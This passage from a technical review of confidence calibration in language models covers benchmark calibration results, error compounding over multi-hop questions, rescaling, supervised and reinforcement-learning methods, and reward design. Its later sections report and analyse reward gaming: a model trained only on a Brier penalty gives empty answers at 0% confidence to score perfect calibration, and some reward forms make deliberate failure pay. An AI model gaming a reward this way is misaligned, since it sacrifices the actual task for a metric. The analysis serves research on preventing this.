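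The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was slightly overconfident even on SciQ and SAT-EN. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study with the same pattern, in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and smaller ones were overconfident on all tasks.

### Baselines on factual questions

The benchmarks above are mostly multiple-choice, which may make models look better calibrated than they would be if they had to write their own answers. Chhikara (2025) found in *Mind the Confidence Gap* that larger models became significantly better calibrated when they saw wrong alternatives alongside the right answer.

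Chhikara also tested the same nine models on SimpleQA, TriviaQA and FaVIQ, which is derived from real users' questions. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.45 on SimpleQA, 0.32 on FaVIQ and 0.07 on TriviaQA. GPT-4o is an old model, so the differences between datasets are more informative than the individual values.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary models built on the same base. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, the part of Natural Questions with unambiguous answers. The models chose one of ten verbal confidence levels, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Three of the pairs scored as follows:

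| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 64.0% | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 57.0% | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 71.5% | 0.130 | 51.1% | 0.302 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 45.2% | 0.288 |

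Every model is worse calibrated on NonambigQA. If the models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-Instruct's average confidence fell from 85% to 81% while its accuracy fell by 20 points, and R1-Distill-Qwen's fell from 77% to 69% while its accuracy fell by 24 points. The reasoning model's confidence fell about twice as much for the same loss of accuracy, but still only about a third as much as its accuracy did.

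*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models, which were also better calibrated where they were more accurate. They were well calibrated on MMLU and ARC-Challenge (science questions), but poorly calibrated on StrategyQA, SimpleQA and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest correlation among the four models. A model that gave the same excessive confidence on every dataset would have a correlation of exactly −1. Five datasets are too few for a precise estimate, but Gemini's confidence evidently contained very little information about which datasets were hard.

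### Newer models

Overconfidence persists in better models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the verbalised confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models had lower (better) Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right. Even a fairly accurate model can do worse than this baseline if it is overconfident. On four-option questions, a model that is right 75% of the time but always reports 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.19 for a random guesser that always reports 25%.

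*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers agents from six labs, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. When the evidence was buried, 72% of the wrong answers had at least 80% confidence, and 9% had less than 50%. The 72% alone would not prove overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer 90% confidence also makes all its mistakes at 90%.

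The gap can be much larger on extremely hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only 9 of them (10%), even though it had chosen the problems itself. Accuracy on the hardest LifeEval questions was also about 10%, but the models were overconfident by only 25 points. Low accuracy therefore allows a large gap but does not determine its size. The model's estimates for the conjectures still helped to rank them.

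ConfidenceBench is multiple-choice, and open conjectures differ greatly from short factual questions, so these results are not a baseline for SimpleQA Verified. Getting that baseline for a current model requires testing the model on SimpleQA Verified itself.

### How errors compound over hops

Many of the wrong forecasts about conjectures came from treating a plausible reduction of the problem as a full proof. A model could make a similar mistake on a multi-hop question by reporting its confidence in one step as its confidence in the answer.

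Suppose a model recalls each fact correctly with probability 0.8 and reports 80% confidence in its answers to multi-hop questions. If recall is independent across facts, the model recalls every fact it needs for 64% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions, as in the earlier calculation for MuSiQue. It is therefore overconfident by 16 and 39 percentage points, even though 80% is the right confidence for each fact.

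Independence between hops is a strong assumption, because a model that knows who directed an obscure film probably read about the film and may have learned about the director's other work from the same page. If a model knows each fact 80% of the time, and always knows the facts together or not at all, it knows the whole chain 80% of the time, however long the chain is. If the gaps in its knowledge never overlap, it knows the whole chain 60% of the time for two hops and 20% for four.

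The calculation also assumes that the model needs every fact. If $g$ is the probability of a right answer when at least one fact is missing, then for independent facts:

$$\text{accuracy} = p^k + (1 - p^k)\,g$$

Shortcuts, which are common in HotpotQA, increase $g$. Mistakes can also be harmless. For example, a model that misidentifies Radiohead's singer as Jonny Greenwood will still correctly answer that the singer was born in England. On yes-or-no questions, guessing alone makes $g$ about 0.5.

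The table shows what these possibilities do to a model that reports 80% confidence:

| Assumption | Accuracy, 2 hops | Gap | Accuracy, 4 hops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent facts, all needed | 64% | +16 | 41% | +39 |
| Facts known together or not at all | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Gaps in knowledge never overlap | 60% | +20 | 20% | +60 |
| Independent, $g = 0.25$ | 73% | +7 | 56% | +24 |
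| Independent, $g = 0.5$ | 82% | −2 | 70% | +10 |

On a two-hop yes-or-no question, the same mistake about confidence leaves the model slightly underconfident. This matters for StrategyQA and the yes-or-no questions in 2WikiMultihopQA. MuSiQue should be closest to the first row, because it filters out many of the shortcuts. A model could therefore look well calibrated on HotpotQA because shortcuts make up for the missing facts, but be badly overconfident on MuSiQue.

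### Evidence on the number of hops

As questions require more hops, reasoning accuracy can fall faster than multiplying per-step success rates would predict. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reasoned fully correctly on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. If each hop were an independent step with the same chance of success, the 53% would imply a 73% chance per step, which predicts 39% for three hops and 28% for four. The actual fall may be steeper partly because several models drifted into irrelevant extra steps on four-hop questions. These figures measure whether the reasoning was correct, so accuracy on the final answers could fall more slowly.

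*Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a much weaker effect in chemistry. When reasoning models had the relevant text, they were slightly less accurate on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones, but their accuracy stayed roughly constant as the number of hops increased. This is compatible with multiplying the accuracies of the steps if each step is nearly certain, since 0.98⁴ is 0.92. Without the text, ordinary models did no better on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones. Multiplying accuracies can't explain that unless the single-hop questions asked for more obscure facts.

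The closest evidence on confidence comes from *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), which covers scientific questions that models answer by retrieving documents in steps. The researchers called a model overconfident if it stopped with too little evidence and in fewer steps than the question has hops. Several models did this more often as the number of hops grew from one to four, and GPT-5 did it most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable, and GPT-4o tended to continue too long on two- and three-hop questions.

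Part of that increase follows from the definition, because a model has more opportunities to stop early on a four-hop question than on a one-hop question. A model can also stop early without stating high confidence. MuSiQue would allow a direct test, since its questions have two to four hops. If accuracy falls with each added hop while average confidence stays flat, the confidence probably reflects only a single step. If both fall together, the confidence accounts for the length of the chain.

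### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that works through each hop before giving its confidence may detect a weak one. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Mei and colleagues, however, concluded that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more.

Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Going from low to high reasoning effort on GPQA raised the two models' average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered their average ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. Both barely changed on StrategyQA. More reasoning therefore improved calibration where it helped the models find the answer.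 When a model never learned the fact it needs, more reasoning can't supply it and can make a wrong answer seem better supported.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE is the average confidence in wrong answers. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

Experiments by Yoon and colleagues suggest that the kind of reasoning matters more for calibration than its length. They interrupted the models at eleven points in each chain of thought and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved along the chain, while ordinary models' calibration stayed flat or got worse. Forcing a reasoning model to continue after it had finished did not reliably improve its calibration.

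They then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and had the model give its answer and confidence again:

| Chain of thought | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the part that assesses confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

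Removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration about as much as removing all the reasoning, although accuracy hardly changed. Removing the explicit assessment of confidence had little effect. The model's confidence apparently depends on whether it found serious alternatives to its answer. That is encouraging for multi-hop questions, where a model might consider two candidates for the first hop, but TriviaQA and NonambigQA consist mostly of single-hop questions.

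The 33 of 36 figure warrants some caution because Yoon and colleagues' tables list identical results on every dataset for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. One set is probably a copying error. The three pairs tabulated earlier include neither model and show the same advantage.

### Base models can be well calibrated

All the models so far had further training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Base models have had only pretraining. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are often well calibrated when confidence is measured by how often repeated samples agree in meaning.

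They used a form of the agreement method that groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question and took the largest group's share as the confidence. The prediction was correct if that group matched the reference.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration did not depend on a model's size or accuracy, so there was little sign of the hard-easy effect. When a base model usually gets a question wrong, its sampled answers to that question differ from one another.

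Their explanation is that pretraining penalises miscalibration. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer but is right only 60% of the time. The part of its training loss that depends on this percentage is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

If the model moved 10 percentage points of probability from its top answer to the others, the loss would fall to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at its top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They have experimental evidence, but no proof, that pretraining reaches that point.

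Further training can damage this calibration. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, and one further trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses that raters prefer. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the problem to instruction-tuning in general, but this comparison suggests that preference training in particular is responsible. The damage is not inevitable, since the frequencies of o1-preview's answers roughly matched its accuracy on SimpleQA.

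Base models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, because a model that has to work out its answer can't predict that answer in advance. The models were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even though well under 100% of the samples agreed on it.

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration, but they measured verbalised confidence, which a model gives after it has finished reasoning. Reasoning can make verbalised confidence more accurate while making agreement, which measures how often separate attempts reach the same answer, less accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues did not measure verbalised confidence, so their results do not show that a base model could state its chance of being right if asked.

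They expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, because common misconceptions make the training text unreliable on its questions, but they tested neither this nor multi-hop questions. On multi-hop questions, their theory predicts good calibration when a base model can recall the final answer at once, and possibly poor calibration when it has to find the intermediate facts first. The same benchmark could contain both kinds of question, and a larger model could probably answer more of them at once.

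## Methods for correcting stated confidence

There are three main ways to correct a model's stated confidence. Post-hoc rescaling adjusts the stated values after the model produces them. Supervised training teaches the model to state better-calibrated confidence, using graded examples of its own answers. Reinforcement learning can train the answers and the confidence together.

| Method | Data it needs | Access it needs | What it can change |
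|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rescaling | Graded answers with their confidences | The model's outputs | The level of confidence, but usually not the ranking |
| Supervised training | Questions, with grades for the model's own answers | The model's weights | The level and the ranking |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions with reference answers, for grading new answers throughout training | The model's weights | The level, the ranking, the reasoning and the answers |

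### Rescaling confidence after the fact

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are formulas that turn each stated confidence $q$ into a corrected one, $q'$. Both start from the log-odds, $\text{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant $T$. Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another. The function $\sigma$ then turns the result back into a probability:

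$$q'_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(q)}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad q'_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,\text{logit}(q) + \beta\bigr)$$

To find the constants, one takes a set of graded answers and picks the values that make the corrected confidences fit the grades best. With only one or two constants to fit, a few hundred answers are usually enough. These are the results for three confidences, with constants chosen for illustration:

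| Stated confidence | Temperature, $T = 2$ | Platt, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 55% |
| 80% | 67% | 35% |
| 70% | 60% | 24% |

Temperature scaling in this form cannot move a confidence across 50%, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. If a model is right 12% of the time and always states 90%, no temperature makes it calibrated, but Platt scaling can. This limit doesn't apply when the temperature acts on the scores of many competing answers. Si and colleagues used it that way, and corrected confidences on HotpotQA fell as low as 10%. A stated confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so one has to cap it at a value such as 99% before scaling.

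Both formulas are increasing functions (Platt scaling only when $\alpha$ is positive), so they leave AUROC unchanged, as relabelling did for the inflated model. This holds only if every answer goes through the same function. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for every HotpotQA answer but is right on 80% of comparison questions and 50% of bridge questions. Fitting each type separately would change the confidences to 80% and 50%, which would raise AUROC above 0.50.

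Whether rescaling is enough depends on which measure of confidence is rescaled. Damani and colleagues measured confidence in two ways for a model they had trained only to answer correctly. On HotpotQA, its verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, so rescaling could at best give every answer the same confidence, 63%. The average probability of its answer tokens had almost the same ECE (0.36) but an AUROC of 0.72, so rescaling it should produce a confidence that is roughly calibrated and useful for finding errors.

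Temperature scaling can also act earlier, on the probabilities from which the model samples its answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested this on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. They divided the scores of all possible next tokens by a single constant, sampled several responses, grouped the responses by meaning and calculated confidence from the groups. They fitted the constant to reference answers, so fitting it did not require grading the model's own answers.

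This kind of scaling keeps the ranking of the possible next tokens but can change the ranking of the answers to different questions. Suppose the model's most likely answer to question A has a probability of 60%, and a single alternative has the other 40%. For question B, the most likely answer has 50%, and ten alternatives have 5% each. At a temperature of 1, the model is more confident about A. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 69% for A and 91% for B. AUROC can therefore improve or get worse, and the most frequent answer can change.

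Lamb and colleagues report that the fitted temperature consistently improved both calibration and discrimination for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also outperformed two more flexible methods, one that predicts a separate temperature for each position in the response and one that fits two constants for every token in the vocabulary. They argue that flexible methods can reduce their training loss by fitting filler words, which have little to do with whether the answer is right.

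### Supervised training on graded answers

If a model states 95% for nearly everything, rescaling can do little to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Supervised training can teach the model to state different numbers for different answers, but it needs a target confidence for each answer, and nobody knows the true probability that a particular answer is correct. Earlier methods used substitutes, such as the model's accuracy on similar questions or the agreement among repeated samples.

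Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, showed that right-or-wrong grades are enough. The model answers a question and then writes a whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. Before it writes that number, it assigns a probability $w_i$ to each possible number $i$. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is the average Brier penalty over the numbers the model might write:

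$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(a - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model has an 80% chance of writing "90" and a 20% chance of writing "50". If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70. If its answer is right, the loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.06. Training shifts probability towards lower numbers when the answer is wrong and towards higher numbers when it is right.

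If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected penalty for writing $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(a - \tfrac{i}{100}\right)^2\right] = \left(p - \tfrac{i}{100}\right)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term is the same for every $i$, so the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to $p$. A single answer doesn't reveal $p$, but if the model can't distinguish between 100 of its answers and 60 of them are correct, the correct answers push its stated confidence up and the wrong ones push it down until it balances at 60%.

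Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on HotpotQA and four datasets they had not used in training, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows ECE before and after training:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.17 |
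| StrategyQA | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.27 |
| GSM8K | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.21 |

ConfTuner had a lower ECE than two other training methods and a prompting method in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, all except Qwen on StrategyQA and GSM8K. Training removed only a third of Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, so its poor results on other datasets are not mainly a failure to transfer. Uneven transfer is clearer in Llama, where the same training nearly eliminated ECE on HotpotQA and TriviaQA but barely changed it on StrategyQA.

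When Li and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" instead of as a percentage, ConfTuner still had a better AUROC than the other training methods, so the models had learned more than a habit of writing lower percentages.

### Why rewarding only correct answers causes overconfidence

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it generates during training. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

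Rewarding only correct answers does not correct inflated verbalised confidence, because a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model states 5% or 95% confidence. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model stated no confidence during training. When they asked for it at test time, nearly all the model's stated confidences on HotpotQA were between 90% and 100%.

RLVR also inflates confidence measured by agreement or token probabilities, because it makes the model's answers less varied. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 questions, of which 60 have the answer A and 40 have the answer B. Pretraining encourages it to give A a probability of 60%, which is well calibrated. It is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time if it samples its answers at those rates, and 60% of the time if it always answers A. RLVR therefore favours always answering A, which gives 100% agreement and 60% accuracy.

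Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation of overconfidence in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The expected reward on a question is the total probability of the correct responses, so it is highest when wrong responses have zero probability. They conclude that an optimally trained model puts all its probability on a single correct response, unless training explicitly preserves variety. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that splits its probability between two correct responses earns the same reward. But their explanation only requires the model to develop extreme preferences on its training questions. It will then have similar preferences on similar new questions, where the response it prefers may be wrong.

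When Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, its average confidence on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.31 to 0.36, even though the training improved its reasoning.

ECE can also fall while average confidence rises. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLVR raised a model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 40% to 63% and lowered its ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 93% to 100%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

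### How RLCR rewards honest confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) is the method that Damani and colleagues used to correct this. It subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A correct answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 40% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.64 and a wrong one scores −0.16. Higher confidence therefore increases both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

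For an answer that is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true probability, $q = p$, and reduces the reward otherwise. If $p$ is 0.6, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

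A reward like this does not obviously preserve accuracy, because a model could be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that answer earns 0, and an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward. The difference is only 0.01, however, when the attempt's probability of being correct is $p = 0.1$.

The Brier penalty can't be replaced by just any penalty that encourages honest confidence. Take the log penalty, which is $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If one subtracts it from the same correctness reward, an honest attempt earns

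$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The table compares the two rewards with the 0 that a deliberate error earns under either:

| Probability of being correct | Honest attempt, Brier penalty | Honest attempt, log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log penalty, deliberate failure pays whenever the model has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

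Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let $\lambda$ be the reward for a correct answer and $S(q,a)$ the penalty, and suppose the penalty already makes honest confidence optimal. As $p$ increases, the expected reward for an honest attempt changes at the rate

$$\lambda - S(p,1) + S(p,0)$$

Better answers always earn more if this rate is never negative. For the Brier penalty with $\lambda = 1$, the rate is $1 - (1-p)^2 + p^2 = 2p$, which is never negative. For the log penalty, the rate is $\lambda - \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which becomes negative for small enough $p$, however large $\lambda$ is.

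As the chance $p$ of a correct answer increases, the expected reward rises at a rate of $2p$ under RLCR and at a constant rate of 1 under RLVR. Improving that chance from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.10 under RLVR but by only 0.03 under RLCR. Improving it from 80% to 90% increases the expected reward by 0.10 under RLVR and 0.17 under RLCR. Compared with RLVR, RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive to improve on its hardest questions and more incentive to improve on its easiest.

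### Training on questions with missing evidence

A model can learn to vary its confidence only if its training questions differ in how likely it is to answer them correctly. Damani and colleagues created this variation by altering HotpotQA to make HotpotQA-Modified. Its 20,000 training questions fall into three equal groups, missing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs. Every question comes with eight paragraphs, so the model can't tell what is missing by counting paragraphs.

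One method trains the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 32 responses per question. Each response contains the reasoning, the answer, a written analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

One question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but the models were given neither of the relevant paragraphs. The RLVR model answered that he was American. The RLCR model wrote that the paragraphs mentioned only his French and Italian films, and answered "French" with 40% confidence. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so exact match marks "French" wrong and the response receives a reward of −0.16. The model is therefore trained to state the probability that its answer matches the reference wording, which is lower than the probability that a person would accept it.

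The standard HotpotQA test in the next table keeps both relevant paragraphs. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained to estimate whether the RLVR model's answers were correct.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA ECE | Modified accuracy | Modified AUROC | Modified Brier | Modified ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
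| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 30.4% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 46.0% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 46.0% | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 44.4% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA without a clear loss of accuracy, given margins of error of about 3 points on the accuracies. But much of the improvement comes from correcting the overall level of confidence. A model that gave every HotpotQA answer 62% confidence and was right 62% of the time would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR's Brier score is 0.21, so only about 0.03 of its 0.16 improvement over RLVR requires distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

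The same calculation for HotpotQA-Modified gives a Brier score of 0.25 for constant confidence and 0.19 for RLCR. RLCR discriminates better there (AUROC of 0.80 against 0.69), probably because missing paragraphs are an obvious sign that an answer is doubtful. Mistakes are harder to spot when both relevant paragraphs are present.

The size of the improvement also depends on the model, even with the same calibration reward. On HotpotQA, the training task, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.38 for RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.23, compared with 0.36 for RLVR.

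Damani and colleagues also checked whether the confidences in different answers were consistent. They sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one answer can be correct, so the total should not exceed 100%. RLCR's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but were often higher on other datasets.

### The reward or the written analysis

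RLCR differs from RLVR in both its reward and its written analysis of doubts. To separate the two, Damani and colleagues tested each model with and without the analysis on HotpotQA:

| Model | Analysis at test time | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 92 |
| RLVR | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 224 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 113 |
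| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Changing the reward lowered ECE by 0.28 without the analysis, while adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered it by only 0.03. Asking a model to write about its doubts therefore does little unless training has taught it to turn those doubts into a number. Where responses twice as long are impractical, RLCR without the analysis keeps most of the benefit. However, this RLCR model wrote analyses throughout its training, so the experiment doesn't establish that training without them would work as well.

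In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues tested whether the analysis contains useful information by training classifiers to predict correctness, some from RLVR responses and some from RLCR responses with the stated confidence removed. The analysis helped classifiers of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well without it, apparently because a large enough model can find the same warning signs in the reasoning itself.

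### Whether calibration costs accuracy

The RLCR results on HotpotQA suggest that improving calibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Ma and colleagues disagree, based on experiments with mathematics. On the 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-8B was better calibrated but noticeably less accurate when trained with RLCR than with ordinary GRPO.

They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. When a model is overconfident but its confident responses are still correct more often than its hesitant ones, making the confident responses more likely increases accuracy. It also increases average confidence, which is already too high, so calibration gets worse. The conflict exists only while the model is overconfident and its confidence carries some information about correctness.

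RLCR's weaker incentive on hard questions could also contribute. Under RLVR, a given increase in the chance of a correct answer always raises the expected reward by the same amount, but under RLCR it raises the reward by less than that when the chance is below 50%. This would hurt performance more on competition problems than on HotpotQA questions with the evidence supplied.

Ma and colleagues' solution, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), applies a different reward to each part of the response. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward affects only the stated confidence. The calibration reward compares the confidence with the grade of that response and with the share of correct responses in its group. The share is much less noisy than a single grade. If the model is right 60% of the time, a single grade has a standard deviation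 of 0.49, compared with 0.17 for the average of eight grades. But the share is the same for every answer to a question, so on its own it could not teach the model to state lower confidence in a wrong answer than in a right one.

On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. It reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128. Ma and colleagues tested DCPO on mathematics and programming, so its value for factual questions is uncertain.

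A related experiment by Damani and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They took their finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence, using the Brier penalty. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Separating the two goals preserved accuracy and corrected the level of confidence, but the model's confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This isn't a direct test of DCPO, which trains both parts at once and also uses the group's accuracy.

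### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness reward and applied the Brier penalty to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Accuracy fell to zero, while ECE and the Brier score were both a perfect 0.00. Calibration scores can't reveal this kind of failure, so one also has to check accuracy.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards prevent it. They allow any reward that pays $f(q)$ for a correct answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one, where both depend smoothly on the stated confidence. Honest confidence and the best possible answer are an optimal strategy exactly when three conditions hold:

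1. For every confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, $\dfrac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \dfrac{g'(q)}{q}$.
2. This ratio is never positive.
3. As $q$ approaches 0, $f(q)$ is at least as large as $g(q)$.

Under the first condition, a model with a probability $q$ of being correct gains nothing from a small change to a stated confidence of $q$. Under the second, higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. The third ensures that, at near-zero confidence, the reward for a correct answer is at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. If the ratio is always negative, honest confidence is also the only optimum.

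For RLCR, $f(q) = 2q - q^2$ and $g(q) = -q^2$. The ratio is −2 everywhere, and both functions are 0 at $q = 0$, so RLCR only just meets the third condition. Doubling the Brier penalty violates it, because $f(0)$ becomes −1 while $g(0)$ stays at 0. If the model then reports its true probability of being correct, $p$, its expected reward is $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. One could also add a fixed margin between $f$ and $g$, as a reward designed for search agents does.

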